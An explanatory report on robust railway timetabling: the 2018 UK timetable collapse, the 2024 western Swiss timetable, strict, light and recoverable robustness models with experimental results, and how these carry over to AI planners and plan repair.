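On 20 May 2018, Britain's railways introduced the largest timetable revision in their history, changing 46% of train times. The revision was meant to provide more trains and better reliability, but up to 310 scheduled trains each weekday did not run on Northern, which serves the north of England, and up to 470 did not run on Govia Thameslink Railway (GTR), which serves London and the south-east. The Office of Rail and Road's *Independent Inquiry into the Timetable Disruption in May 2018* (2018) traced the failure to events that began well before the new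 timetable took effect.

In the north, the timetable relied on electric trains between Manchester, Bolton and Wigan. Engineers fell behind because the ground was sandier than their survey had indicated and contained uncharted mine workings. They tried to catch up by closing the line over Christmas 2017, but they couldn't finish the foundations. In January 2018, the programme's board postponed the electrification. Northern then had 16 weeks to rebuild its timetable around diesel trains, a job that normally takes 40.

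In the south, the government decided to introduce GTR's new cross-London services more gradually, starting with 18 trains an hour instead of 20. It didn't give final approval until the end of October 2017. Everyone involved had assumed that planners could simply delete two more trains an hour from the draft. Deleting trains can't create a track conflict, but it left some stations with such long gaps between trains that GTR had to rewrite much of the timetable.

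Network Rail, which runs the tracks, should have issued the finished timetable 12 weeks before it took effect on 20 May. In early April, with about six weeks left, planners were still resolving conflicts. Each stage of the preparations depended on earlier ones, so delays spread from stage to stage, as they do from train to train. But the launch date did not move, so the operators had less time for their own work.

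That work included assigning drivers, who need training on each route. Late electrification had left Northern's drivers with less time to train. Another line, from Preston to Blackpool, reopened three weeks late after engineering work, and the drivers' contracts then required retraining. GTR had known since 2016 that it would be short of trained drivers and planned to use pilot drivers through central London. It expected to leave out 80 to 100 trains a day at first and restore them within three weeks. The inquiry found that GTR had relied on past experience and professional judgement to estimate how many drivers it needed, and had apparently not stress-tested the plan.

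According to the inquiry's findings, late planning was the main cause. The inquiry did not blame an optimizer for removing too much buffer, and it found no evidence that timetabling technology was a primary cause. Nobody can say exactly how much of the disruption late planning caused. The inquiry could not say whether GTR would have run a reliable service even if its timetable had been ready earlier, and a strike made matters worse on Northern. The report was also interim and relied on information the companies had volunteered.

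Still, the failure resembled model exploitation in one respect, because the timetable assumed train crews the operators didn't have. The delay model of Kroon and colleagues has the same gap, since it leaves out crew connections. Simulating the timetable with random delays of a few minutes would not have revealed the shortage of drivers, and no realistic buffer would have made up for it. By the end of the year, the industry had set up a programme office to manage the risks of preparing new timetables, according to the Office of Rail and Road's final report.

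### Western Switzerland, December 2024

Swiss planners deliberately traded speed for punctuality. On 15 December 2024, SBB replaced the basic timetable of French-speaking Switzerland, which dated from the early 2000s. According to CTSO's *Horaire CFF 2025* (2024), a statement from SBB and the region's seven cantons, railways had kept adding trains to the old timetable and growing passenger numbers had made stops longer, until too little spare time remained. An SBB fact sheet adds that many connections worked only if trains arrived to the minute. SBB had also hoped to cut running times with trains that compensate for leaning in curves, but gave up on the technology.

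The slides that citrap-vaud published compare planned and actual running times on two stretches of line.

| | Old timetable | Actual running time | New timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter stretch | 21 min | 21 min 50 s | 22 min |
| Longer stretch | 44 min | 44 min 36 s | 46 min |

On the shorter stretch, 50 seconds of the extra minute corrected a running time that had been too short, which left 10 seconds of buffer. On the longer stretch, 36 seconds were a correction and 84 seconds were buffer. The old timetable therefore had too little buffer on these lines, and its running times were too short even for an ordinary day.

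The canton of Vaud's transport department, DGMR (2024), lists 2 extra minutes between Sion and Lausanne and 3 between Lausanne and Bern, added for punctuality. The fastest trains between Geneva and Lausanne also take longer, 39 minutes instead of 35, but because of a new stop at Renens rather than added buffer.

Punctuality rose in the first year of the new timetable, but it had already been rising. The table combines figures from the slides, Bluewin's *Rail traffic SBB further increases punctuality in 2024* (2025) and SBB's press release *FFS* (2026).

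| Year | Western Switzerland | All of Switzerland | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 89.4% | 92.5% | 3.1 |
| 2023 | 89.2% | 92.5% | 3.3 |
| 2024 | 91.9% | 93.2% | 1.3 |
| 2025 | 93.4% | 94.1% | 0.7 |

SBB credits the new timetable with the improvement in the west. But punctuality there rose by 2.7 points in 2024, when the timetable was in force for only the last 17 days, and by 1.5 points in 2025. The national figure rose by 0.9 points in 2025, so the west gained 0.6 points more than the country as a whole. That difference is a better guide to the timetable's effect than the full 1.5 points, but it is still rough, partly because the national figure includes the west.

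Other things also changed in 2025. SBB's *Rapport de gestion des CFF*, its annual report for that year, credits reliable trains and equipment, good weather and a better spread of construction work over the year, and acknowledges that luck played a part. Punctuality also improved in the eastern and central regions. Punctuality fell from 92.6% to 92.1% in Italian-speaking Ticino, but strikes and late trains from Italy make that region a poor comparison.

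Even within the west, the extra minutes were only one part of the change. Almost every train got a new departure time. Outside peak hours, SBB stopped running direct trains between Geneva and the towns at the foot of the Jura, because it could not run them reliably on the crowded line between Lausanne and Geneva. Removing these trains probably helped punctuality, but Léman Express (2024) reported that the new timetable had 15% more trains in the region, which would normally make delays more likely to spread.

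Longer planned times also improve measured punctuality, even when trains run no faster. A train that takes 24 minutes is 3 minutes late if the timetable allows 21, but only 2 minutes late if it allows 22. The share of connections made is harder to improve this way. In 2025, passengers in the west made 98.9% of their connections, slightly more than the national 98.6%, but SBB's release gives no earlier figure for the region.

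The benefit to a commuter is modest. Le News' *Swiss railways set a new punctuality record* (2026) calculates that the average Swiss train commuter would have arrived late 28 times in 2025, which implies about 475 trips. For the same number of trips in western Switzerland, the full rise in punctuality from 91.9% to 93.4% would mean about seven fewer late arrivals a year. Two extra minutes on every trip would add almost 16 hours of planned travel. Actual travel time would increase by less, because some trains were already taking longer than the old timetable allowed.

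## Strict, light and recoverable robustness in timetabling

Adding two minutes to a Swiss train's schedule makes delays less likely, and the method of Kroon and colleagues lowers the average delay, but neither guarantees anything about a particular day. Robust optimization starts instead from a list of situations, called scenarios, that the timetable has to handle. A strictly robust timetable works unchanged in every scenario, while a recoverable one may need a limited repair. Light robustness gives up the guarantee and gets as close to the strict timetable as a fixed limit on extra travel time allows.

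### The nominal problem and its strict version

The basic timetable model of Liebchen and colleagues is a linear program, which means that the planned times appear only in sums, multiplied by constants. Solvers handle such problems quickly even when they are large. With planned times π and minimum durations t(e) as before, and w(e) for the number of passengers in activity e, the problem is

minimize Σ w(e)(π_j − π_i) subject to π_j − π_i ≥ t(e) for every activity e.

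Now suppose that any run or stop can take Δ longer than its minimum, but that only one does so on any given day. On the day when activity e overruns, an unchanged timetable works only if it allows at least t(e) + Δ for e. Every run and stop has such a day, and the published times are the same on all of them. The strictly robust timetable must therefore satisfy

π_j − π_i ≥ t(e) + Δ for every run and stop.

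Strict robustness gives the same timetable whether only one activity overruns or all of them do, so a train with 20 runs and stops gets 20Δ of buffer against a single disturbance of Δ. Liebchen and colleagues conclude that strict robustness is too conservative for timetabling, even with a list of scenarios this short.

Suppose a trip consists of three 10-minute steps in a row, and at most one of them overruns, by 4 minutes. The strict plan allows 14 minutes for each step, so the trip takes 42 minutes, even though the steps can never take more than 30 + 4 = 34 minutes in total. The railway can instead let later steps start late, schedule the steps to start at minutes 0, 10 and 20, and promise passengers an arrival at minute 34. If the first step overruns, the second starts at 14, the third starts at 24 and the train arrives at 34. An overrun in the second or third step leads to the same arrival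 time.

### Light robustness

Fischetti and Monaci proposed a way to limit the cost of robustness in advance. The planner first finds the best nominal timetable, with total travel time z*, and decides what percentage of extra travel time is acceptable. In the version that Goerigk and Schöbel (2010) give in *An Empirical Analysis of Robustness Concepts for Timetabling*, the problem then becomes

minimize Σ γ(e)

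subject to

- π_j − π_i ≥ t(e) for every activity,
- Σ w(e)(π_j − π_i) ≤ (1 + α) z*,
- π_j − π_i ≥ t(e) + Δ − γ(e), with γ(e) ≥ 0.

Here α is the acceptable loss, and γ(e) is the part of the strict buffer that activity e lacks. (Goerigk and Schöbel make the buffer proportional to each activity's duration, rather than a constant Δ.) The first constraint keeps the timetable feasible on an ordinary day. If α is large enough to allow every buffer in full, all the γ(e) are zero and the result is the strict timetable.

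In the three-step example, a cap of 34 minutes leaves room for 4 of the 12 minutes of strict buffer. The total shortfall is 8 minutes however the planner divides those 4 among the steps, so this basic version rates all the divisions equally. It measures how much buffer each activity lacks, but it doesn't measure how far a delay there would spread. A planner who wants to account for that spread has to give some activities more weight than others.

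### Recoverable robustness

Liebchen and colleagues make the repair part of the plan. The planner chooses a timetable x together with an algorithm A that will repair it. If scenario s occurs, A produces the repaired timetable A(x, s), which must belong to P(s), the set of timetables that trains can keep in that scenario. With S for the set of scenarios, the problem is

minimize f(x) + g(λ)

subject to A(x, s) ∈ P(s) and d(A(x, s)) ≤ λ for every s in S.

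The function f is the planned travel time, and d is the penalty for the repair. The recovery budget λ limits d, and g is the penalty for a larger budget. A planner can fix λ beforehand or optimize it together with travel time. Grafe and Schöbel (2022), for example, fix one limit for total delay and another for missed connections, both weighted by the number of passengers.

Strict robustness is the special case in which the only permitted algorithm returns x unchanged. At the other extreme, an unlimited repair could replace the whole timetable each day, and the published one would mean little. Like the worst-case guarantees for AI planners, the guarantee of recoverable robustness covers only the scenarios in S, and Liebchen and colleagues leave large disturbances out of that set because they think a published timetable shouldn't be designed for catastrophes.

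The simplest repair is to delay events according to the propagation rule. Without a limit on delay, every timetable in the basic model would count as recoverable, because trains can always run later. Liebchen and colleagues therefore limit passengers' total delay at their destinations and, optionally, the delay of any single arrival.

In the three-step example, a budget of zero for the final arrival gives the 34-minute plan, and a budget of 4 minutes gives the nominal 30-minute plan. Between these, each extra minute of permitted delay shortens the planned travel time by a minute.

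The budget also determines where the buffer belongs. The 34-minute plan has all of it in the last step, so passengers who get off at either earlier stop can be 4 minutes late. If delays at all three stops count equally, the worst case is an overrun in the first step, which causes a total delay of 8 minutes. Splitting the buffer into 1⅓, 2 and ⅔ minutes across the three steps lowers the worst total to 3⅓ minutes. The planned trip still takes 34 minutes, but the train can now reach the last stop 3⅓ minutes late.

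### Connections, and repairs that require no foresight

Breaking a connection is another possible repair. Deciding which connections to break and which trains to delay is called "delay management". Liebchen and colleagues include broken connections in their model by adding a third limit, on the number of passengers who miss a connection. The model leaves out cancelling and rerouting trains, which real dispatchers can also do.

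Once the repair involves choices, the optimizer could use information about later disturbances, which is why Kroon and colleagues left dispatching out of their model. For example, the optimizer could hold a train at 10:05 on days when nothing goes wrong later, but send it off on days when a track is blocked at 10:30. A timetable that stays within its recovery budget only because of such repairs will exceed the budget in practice. The repair algorithm therefore has to make the same decision in any two scenarios that are identical up to the moment of the decision. Liebchen and colleagues call such an algorithm non-anticipative.

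Pure delay propagation meets this requirement automatically. Each train leaves as soon as it can, whatever happens afterwards, so the 34-minute promise doesn't depend on knowing what will happen later. Deciding which connections to keep is much harder. Even quite restricted versions of the problem are PSPACE-hard. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, this means no fast general method can even check whether a proposed strategy stays within the budget.

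Simple waiting rules avoid the difficulty. For each pair of train types, a table gives the longest time one will wait for the other. A local train might wait up to 10 minutes for a high-speed train, while a high-speed train doesn't wait for a local one. Dispatchers can look up the rule immediately, and passengers can understand it. The optimizer chooses the waiting times and the timetable together.

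Liebchen and colleagues show with an example why the two should be considered together. Some passengers change from local train A to local train B, and others change from B to high-speed train C. Local trains wait up to 7 minutes for each other, but C waits only 2 minutes for a local train. If A is late, B may leave 7 minutes late and its passengers may miss C. The railway could make C wait longer, or it could cover the 5-minute difference in waiting times by adding a 5-minute buffer to the connection between B and C.

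Under the model's rules, B waits the full 7 minutes even if A is known to be half an hour late. A human dispatcher would probably send B off on time.

### Keeping the problem small enough to solve

The full recoverable problem contains a separate repaired timetable for every scenario. Liebchen and colleagues found a shortcut for repairs that are linear programs, such as delay propagation. If the overruns on any day total at most Δ, the worst cases are the days when a single activity overruns by the full Δ. The program then needs only one repaired timetable per activity, even though the overrun could be divided among activities in infinitely many ways.

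The shortcut requires much more computation when several activities can each overrun by Δ, because a network with 379 activities has 71,631 pairs and about 9 million groups of three. Large connected disruptions are therefore hard to include, whether or not a timetable should prepare for them.

The original planning problem doesn't have to be a linear program. The planner can keep an existing optimizer and link it to the repair model through the buffers. Liebchen and colleagues report a test of this on train platforming. The arrival and departure times are given, and the planner assigns each train a platform, a path into the station and a path out. A delay spreads when one train is late to free a platform or path that another needs.

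At Palermo's main station, the recoverable method reduced the worst-case propagated delay by between 14% and 35% in seven periods of the day. The average reduction across all the stations in the study was about a quarter. Both methods found places for the same number of trains. The reductions are relative to the ordinary method, which already discouraged using conflicting paths shortly after one another.

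This was possible because many assignments handle equally many trains, and some spread delays much less than others. Computing time increased, from 7 seconds to more than an hour for the period from 7:30 to 9:00. The delay figures come from the same model that the new method optimized, which has one disturbance at a time and no dispatcher to switch a train to another platform. They show a better assignment within that model but don't measure punctuality at the station.

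### Four Italian lines

Fischetti, Salvagnin and Zanette (2007), in *Fast Approaches to Improve the Robustness of a Railway Timetable*, tested light robustness on four lines of the Italian operator Trenitalia, each with 33 to 127 trains. They compared it with the method Kroon and colleagues used, stochastic programming, which minimizes average delay over a sample of days.

Their most detailed method, called "fat", contains a complete repaired timetable for each of 50 sample days. A "slim" method uses 400 days but adds up only the part of each disturbance that the local buffer doesn't absorb. It has an unweighted and a weighted version. In the weighted version, buffer near the start of a trip counts for more because a delay there can affect every later station. The light method uses the same weights but no sample days. It aims to give each activity a buffer that would absorb a typical disturbance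 half the time.

All the methods kept the trains in their original order. Fischetti and colleagues then tested the timetables on 500 random days and added up the delays at all stations. The table shows the average total delay for the four lines together, in minutes. The percentages are the permitted loss of efficiency. Efficiency is a score that falls when trains take longer or leave at a time other than the one requested.

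| Method | No loss | 1% | 10% | 20% | Computing time at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 49,628 | 46,537 | 34,762 | 27,235 | 10,609 s |
| Slim, weighted | 49,887 | 47,116 | 35,398 | 28,072 | 1,305 s |
| Light, weighted | 50,346 | 47,501 | 37,398 | 31,429 | 3 s |
| Slim, unweighted | 50,577 | 48,718 | 40,448 | 34,019 | 862 s |

With a permitted efficiency loss of 10%, the light method left 8% more delay than the fat one but took 3 seconds instead of nearly three hours. The difference in delay grew to 15% when the permitted loss was 20%. The light method aims for a fixed amount of buffer on each activity, and once it reaches that amount, it has no sound criterion for placing the rest.

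Placing the buffer well mattered more than having detailed information about the disturbances. The unweighted slim method spread the buffer almost evenly along each trip. It did worse than the light method, even though it used 400 sample days and the light method used none. Allocating buffer in proportion to travel time, a rule often used in practice, gave similar results on the line for which Fischetti and colleagues show it.

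In the fat method's timetables with a 10% loss, the average minute of buffer lay only about 19% of the way along a trip. The 34-minute plan has its buffer at the end because only its last arrival counts. Fischetti and colleagues counted delays at every station, which favours early buffer, as in Kroon and colleagues' two-trip example.

The efficiency score makes the loss from adding buffer time look larger than it would to a passenger. On one line, a 10% loss in the score corresponded to buffer of only about 2.2% of travel time, and that buffer reduced total delay by about a sixth with either the fat or the light method.

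Keeping the original order of the trains probably reduced robustness only slightly. When Fischetti and colleagues let the light method change the order, robustness didn't improve on two of the lines and improved by at most 4.3% on the others. They caution that order may matter more on a complicated network than on single lines. The test days followed the same kind of distribution as the sample days, so the results don't show how the timetables would cope with other kinds of disturbance.

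The Italian tests had no dispatcher who could break connections. *Computing Delay Resistant Railway Timetables* (Liebchen, Schachtebeck and colleagues, 2007) applied an extended form of light robustness to part of the German network and included a dispatcher, computing the best connection decisions for each set of delays. The timetables reduced passengers' delays for a fairly small increase in planned travel time, mainly when the disturbances were short. Good dispatching reduced the delays further, so buffer and dispatching weren't simply substitutes for each other.

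### Two kinds of uncertainty

Goerigk and Schöbel compared the concepts on one network, sized to match Germany's intercity system. It covers trains between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. and has 377 events and 379 activities. Those numbers imply only about one connection or headway per train, so the trains affect each other less than on a crowded railway.

They considered two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, every run and stop can take up to a certain percentage longer, as in bad weather, and they raised this percentage from 0 to 30%. In the second, only one activity overruns, but by up to 100%, as when a track is blocked.

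The light timetable could add up to 10% to total travel time. For comparison, Goerigk and Schöbel also stretched the whole nominal timetable by 6%. They proposed their own concept, recovery to optimality, which means finding a timetable close to the best ones for many scenarios. In its simplest form, the planner computes the best timetable for each of a random sample of scenarios, then averages each event's times across these timetables.

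They measured the planned travel time of each timetable, the total delay needed to repair it, and how often it worked without repair. The table summarizes the results.

| Concept | Everything somewhat slow | One activity very slow |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Longest travel time, but perhaps acceptable | Travel time far too long |
| Light | Slightly cheaper repairs than recoverable | Cheaper repairs than recoverable, and quite often none needed |
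| Recoverable | Moderate travel time and repair cost | Moderate travel time, repairs only slightly cheaper than nominal |
| Average of best timetables | Moderate travel time, cheap repairs | Close to nominal in both travel time and repair cost |

No concept was best in both columns. Strict robustness suits the first kind of uncertainty better because all the activities can overrun on the same day, so each may need its buffer. Under the second kind, the event will happen to only one activity, but strict robustness still protects every activity from it. If that event can double an activity's duration, the strict timetable takes twice as long as the nominal one.

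By contrast, the average of the best timetables can have too little buffer. When only one activity differs from normal in each scenario, the sampled timetables are nearly the same as the nominal one, so their average contains hardly any buffer for the activity that overruns.

The light timetable is allowed 10% extra travel time, which is enough for the full strict buffer when the possible overruns are small. When they are too large for the allowance to cover that buffer, the timetable almost never works unchanged under the first kind of uncertainty. The recoverable timetable seldom works unchanged either, but this is not a failure because it is designed to be repaired.

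Under the first kind of uncertainty, the recoverable timetable contained more buffer per activity than the strict one, yet its total travel time was shorter. It put much of the buffer where few passengers would have longer journeys as a result.

The comparison of repair costs may be unfair to the recoverable timetable. Goerigk and Schöbel describe their 1,000 test scenarios as random draws from the first kind of uncertainty. If they used the same kind to test the timetables designed for a single large overrun, the recoverable timetable was tested on days it wasn't designed for, which would help explain its poor result in the second column. The ranking also depends on the chosen allowance and recovery budget, and could change with a larger budget or a smaller allowance.

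### Timetables that repeat every hour

Many passenger timetables repeat every hour, but delays vary from hour to hour. *Recoverable Robust Periodic Timetabling* (Grafe and Schöbel, 2023) accounts for this by copying the hourly timetable over several hours and computing a separate repair for each delay scenario. The repair can delay trains, change their order or break connections, and a passenger who misses a connection loses an hour. The optimizer minimizes planned travel time plus the delay in the worst scenario.

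The combined problem is very hard to solve, so they tested it on a small network with 156 events and 188 activities, without minimum headways between trains. In each scenario, a random 1% of events and activities had a disturbance of 1 to 15 minutes. They compared the result with a timetable optimized only for planned travel time.

With 20 or more scenarios over four hours, the recoverable timetable added 1.87% to planned travel time and reduced the worst-case delay by 24.85%. Across all tests, the added travel time ranged from 0 to 3.77% and the reduction in delay from 4.92% to 24.85%. In one test, the delay fell by 9.21% with no increase in travel time. As with the platforms in Palermo, the ordinary optimizer had picked one of several equally good plans without accounting for delays.

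These reductions are probably somewhat overstated. The optimizer chose its timetable using the same 10 to 35 scenarios that Grafe and Schöbel used for the comparison, so the optimizer's curse applies. Fischetti and colleagues avoided this by generating separate test days. The model also chooses each repair using information about the whole scenario. This helps both timetables, but a real dispatcher would lack that foresight and probably do worse with either.

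Grafe (2024), in *Recoverable Robust Periodic Timetabling in Public Transport*, compared the recoverable timetable with strict and light ones on the same kind of small network. The periodic model sets a minimum and a maximum duration for each activity. If a single disturbance is larger than the difference between them, no strictly robust timetable exists. Grafe therefore kept the disturbances in the first experiment small enough for one to exist, but strict robustness still had by far the longest travel time, counting planned time and worst-case delay.

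In the second experiment, 5% of activities had disturbances of up to 15 minutes, which ruled out the strict timetable. The recoverable timetable added 1.4% to 1.7% to planned travel time and reduced worst-case delay by 16% to 18%. The sum of the two fell by only about 4%, because planned travel time makes up most of it.

The light timetable did only slightly better than the nominal one. In the main comparison, Grafe allowed it only 0.16% extra planned travel time, about a tenth of what the recoverable timetable used. Its weights also ignored an activity's position in the trip, although taking position into account had helped in Italy. These differences may explain why the result seems to contradict the Italian ones.

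Light robustness was still faster, taking between 1 and 3 seconds in both experiments, while the recoverable problem took up to 42 minutes on this small network. Fixing the recovery budget in advance often made the recoverable problem even harder, and some versions didn't finish within an hour. Large networks can't yet be solved exactly, so Grafe also developed faster approximate methods.

Other researchers have applied recoverable robustness to other kinds of plans. In *Benders Decomposition for Robust Tactical Railway Crew Scheduling* (2024), the plan is a set of templates for crew duties, made before anyone knows exactly which tasks each week will bring. Planners repair the plan by adding duties, and it counts as robust if it needs few additions. The method relies on past schedules for its scenarios, which have to be realistic and varied enough. *Exact Methods for Solving k-Delete Recoverable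 Robust 0-1 Problems Under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2026) extends the idea beyond railways to problems made up of yes-or-no choices.

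## Which timetabling methods carry over to AI planners

Railways guard against an over-optimistic timetable in four main ways. They check it in a more detailed model, add buffer time, simulate random disturbances, and plan for a limited repair. Each method needs something that a railway has and an AI planner may lack.

### Two steps that share a machine

Suppose a workshop has to complete three 10-minute steps. Steps A and B can happen in either order, and step C needs the results of both. The planner's model lets A and B run in parallel, so it predicts 20 minutes. The planner adds a 4-minute buffer and sets a deadline of 24 minutes. But A and B need the same machine, which can do only one at a time, so the work takes 30 minutes and finishes 6 minutes late.

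The buffer would have been enough if one step had taken 14 minutes instead of 10. But the error from a missing constraint depends on how heavily the plan relies on the omission, not on how much the durations vary. If five steps shared the machine instead of two, the planner would schedule all five at once and still predict 20 minutes, but the work would take 60.

Simulating disturbances in the same model only makes the promise look well tested. Suppose each step takes extra time, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 minute. The work then finishes within 24 minutes in about 85% of simulations, but never in the real workshop, where it takes at least 30 minutes.

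Checking the plan in a model that includes the machine shows that A and B both occupy it from minute 0 to minute 10. As in the micro–macro loop, the planner can raise the minimum gap between their starts from zero to 10 minutes, the length of the overlap, and search again. It then finds the best feasible plan, which takes 30 minutes, before anyone has promised anything.

Without the check, the workshop discovers the problem when B can't start. It can run B after A and then C, which again takes 30 minutes. This repair is enough if the recovery budget allows the work to finish 6 minutes late and nothing irreversible has happened. If somebody has already mixed glue for B that sets in 5 minutes, the workshop loses the glue however it reschedules the steps.

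| Method | What it needs | Does an AI planner have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed check | A trusted finer model, and a way to correct the simple one | Often in games and simulators, seldom elsewhere |
| Buffer | The right constraints, and a rough idea of how much durations vary | Sometimes, mainly for repeated tasks |
| Simulated disturbances | Known kinds of disturbance, with realistic sizes | Sometimes, but not for omissions that nobody suspects |
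| Limited repair | Quick detection, time to repair and reversible actions | Often in scheduling and in software with an undo function, less often on a robot |

### Where a finer model would come from

An AI planner can search for a plan with one model and test the final plan in a second, as railways do. The second model can be too slow for the search, as long as it is fast enough to test a single plan. A robotics team that plans with a learned model may have a physics simulator it can use for this test. The simulator would run only the final plan, whereas the planner in Tian and colleagues' study scores 9,000 candidates in its learned model.

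The planner also has to be able to use what the check finds. A railway's simple model already contains a minimum gap for each pair of trains on the same track, so a correction changes one number. A world model written as code may need a new rule, and language models have had trouble inferring such rules from examples. A learned model has no single number to change, but its developers can retrain it or add a separate test that rejects plans with the same fault.

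Sometimes no finer model is available, but someone suspects that the existing one omits something. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) describes planning with a model whose author has marked conditions that might apply. A plan's robustness is the probability that it works once the true conditions are filled in. If the workshop's manager thinks there is a 30% chance that A and B need the same machine, the parallel plan has a robustness of 0.7 and the sequential plan has a robustness of 1. The planner can look for a plan whose robustness exceeds a chosen threshold, or make an existing plan more robust within a cost limit. The method accounts only for omissions that someone suspects, so it doesn't help if the manager never considers that A and B might need the same machine.

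### Schedules that react to durations

AI researchers have their own theory of schedules with uncertain durations. A simple temporal network is a set of events with limits on the time between them, much like the basic timetable model. A simple temporal network with uncertainty also contains activities whose durations the planner can't choose. *Security Constraints in Temporal Role-Based Access-Controlled Workflows (Extended Version)* (2015) uses a definition in which each of these "contingent links" has a minimum and a maximum duration, and the actual duration is known only when the activity ends.

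Suppose a part comes out of an oven after 10 to 12 minutes and has to enter a press within a minute. An operator who watches the oven can start the press when the part appears, so the network is dynamically controllable, meaning that all its limits can be met by reacting to durations as they become known. It isn't strongly controllable, which would require fixed start times that work for every possible duration. The press would have to start at minute 12 or later in case the part is slow, but at minute 11 or earlier in case it is quick.

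Suppose the press also has to start warming up exactly 3 minutes before the part comes out. An operator could do this only by knowing the oven time in advance, so the network is no longer dynamically controllable. It is still weakly controllable, because a valid schedule exists for each possible oven time.

Dynamic controllability doesn't allow decisions to depend on knowing future events, and Liebchen and colleagues set the same rule for timetable repairs. Checking it is tractable, as Morris, Muscettola and Vidal (2001) showed, unlike deciding which railway connections to keep. The temporal network is simpler because the operator decides only when to do things, not which constraints to drop. Hunsberger, Posenato and Combi (2012), in *The Dynamic Controllability of Conditional STNs with Uncertainty*, extended the networks to plans that branch on observations, such as the result of a medical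 test.

A factory can use the theory to certify a schedule. The method in *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) computes a nominal schedule, then turns it into a temporal network and checks whether the network is dynamically controllable. If the check fails, the method adjusts the earlier stages and repeats the check. With a schedule that passes, the factory will meet every hard deadline as long as each duration stays within its stated bounds.

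The guarantee covers machine conflicts only because a separate step adds them to the network as chains of tasks that use the same machine. Suppose each task in the workshop takes 10 to 12 minutes. Without the chain, the network is dynamically controllable with a deadline of 24 minutes, since the work takes at most 12 + 12 minutes. With the chain, the work takes 30 to 36 minutes, so the check fails. The same method can therefore certify or reject the impossible deadline, depending on whether someone has added the chain.

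### Repairing a plan or starting again

In recoverable robustness, the planner prepares for repairs in advance. Liebchen and colleagues distinguish limits on what the repair may change from limits on the computing power it may use, and they let the planner compute useful information beforehand and pass it to the repair method. AI research on plan repair usually starts from a plan that has already failed.

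One reason to repair a plan is to keep most of it. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) recounts a 2006 experiment by Fox and colleagues in which repairs changed 8.9% of a plan's first-step actions and planning from scratch changed 66.0%. However, Nebel and Koehler had already proved that, in the worst case, reusing a plan takes as much computation as making a new one.

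*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to fix a travel itinerary after a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable. In full replanning, a language model extracts the traveller's requirements and a solver builds a new itinerary. In hierarchical repair, a program treats the itinerary as a tree of tasks, replaces the part that failed and moves up the tree if that doesn't work. In local editing, a language model adds, replaces or deletes individual items.

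| Method | Success, one disruption | Items changed | Success, several disruptions | Items changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning, best language model | 97.0% | 6.6 | 93.0% | 9.1 |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 1.0 | 89.0% | 2.2 |
| Local editing, three language models | 67.0–88.6% | 1.0 | 67.0–75.5% | 2.1–2.2 |

The numbers of changes are averages over successful repairs. With one disruption, hierarchical repair did as well as full replanning and left much more of the trip unchanged. With several disruptions, it solved slightly fewer cases and reached its 5-minute time limit in 12 of 200. Full replanning's success rate also varied with the language model, and was between 84% and 91% with the other two models.

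In these tests, the software started with a list of what had become unavailable and an updated database, and the traveller hadn't left home. The workshop equivalent would be starting the repair after somebody had added the shared machine to the model and before anyone had mixed the glue. The results show that AI systems can repair plans well under these convenient conditions, but the tests didn't cover whether a system can detect an omission or recover halfway through a trip.

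Tewari's paper is a theory of when repair is worthwhile. Let d be the share of the remaining actions that the damage affects, directly or through other actions. A repair is then worth

V − L(d) − C_r(d) − σD_r(d),

and a new plan is worth

V − C_p − σD_p.

V is the value of the best new plan, L is how much worse the repaired plan is, C_r and C_p are the amounts of computing required, and D_r and D_p are the numbers of changes. The "stability price" σ is how much each change disrupts people or systems relying on the old plan. Repair is the better choice when d is below a threshold. When both values are too low, the agent should give up or ask for help.

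Suppose computing is free and the repaired itinerary is £28 worse than a new one. If the repair changes 1 item and the new plan changes 6.6, as in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, the repair avoids 5.6 changes. The traveller should then prefer the repair whenever each change costs more than £28/5.6 = £5.

If replanning takes negligible time and computation, the only reason to keep an old plan is the disruption that changing it would cause. Changing a railway timetable disrupts passengers and crews who rely on the published times. A robot arm that moves a cube on its own can change its seventh movement without inconveniencing anyone, so limiting changes to its plan would achieve little. The limit on its recovery should instead apply to the extra time or the damage. Limits on changes make more sense for a travel agent that has already made bookings, or for robots that share a workshop.

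The damage also depends on how the actions are connected. If a random action in a chain of ten breaks down, it affects 5.5 actions on average, counting itself. In two separate chains of five, it affects 3. But the planner has to calculate this from its own model, which in the workshop contains no link between A and B. A breakdown during A therefore seems to delay only C, although B is waiting for the machine too. Tewari checked the theory numerically on more than a million cases, but these were calculations within the theory rather than tests of AI agents.

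Some repair methods assume more time or freedom than a working system has. *One Readout, Many Repairs* (2026), which deals with AI agents that use software tools, measures the repair budget in attempts, each starting again from the initial state. This works on a test copy of a database, which can be reset, but not after an agent has sent real emails. *Learning to recover* (2026) is closer to railway practice. It trains a new repair policy for each week's schedule of log trucks, using newly simulated disruptions in each of 50 rounds, and allows 15 minutes to respond to a disruption. The haulier knows its plan before the week begins and has a simulator for the kinds of disruption it expects. This method wouldn't suit a robot about to drop a cube, which doesn't have days to prepare or 15 minutes to respond.

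### Repairing the model as well

If the workshop repairs today's plan but not the model, tomorrow's plan will run A and B in parallel again. Correcting the model can be hard because several corrections may fit what happened. If B doesn't start, the machine may be able to do only one job at a time, or it may be unable to do B at all. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) is about how to act while several explanations remain possible. Here, finishing A and then trying B is sensible under either explanation, and will show which is right.

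A cruder approach is to keep the planner away from any place where a prediction has failed. For the cart in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, one collision is enough, because the wall is a single point on the track. On a flat surface, the boundary of the forbidden region is a curve, and the planner may have to hit it in many places before it learns to avoid all of it. The number of collisions needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the boundary. This may be acceptable for a simulated cart, but not where each collision causes damage.

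### States with no way back

A plan can be repaired only from a state where the goal is still reachable. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (2026) studies agents that use up an irreplaceable resource while unsure which of several models is right. They can use some of the resource to find out, or move to a state from which one plan works under every model. Some standard planners failed because they used up their margin for recovery on identifying the right model, without checking whether any plan would still work under every model afterwards. When the tests included sudden shocks, these planners' worst-case failure rates reached 25–40%. More cautious planners stayed within the permitted failure rate but seldom reached the goal.

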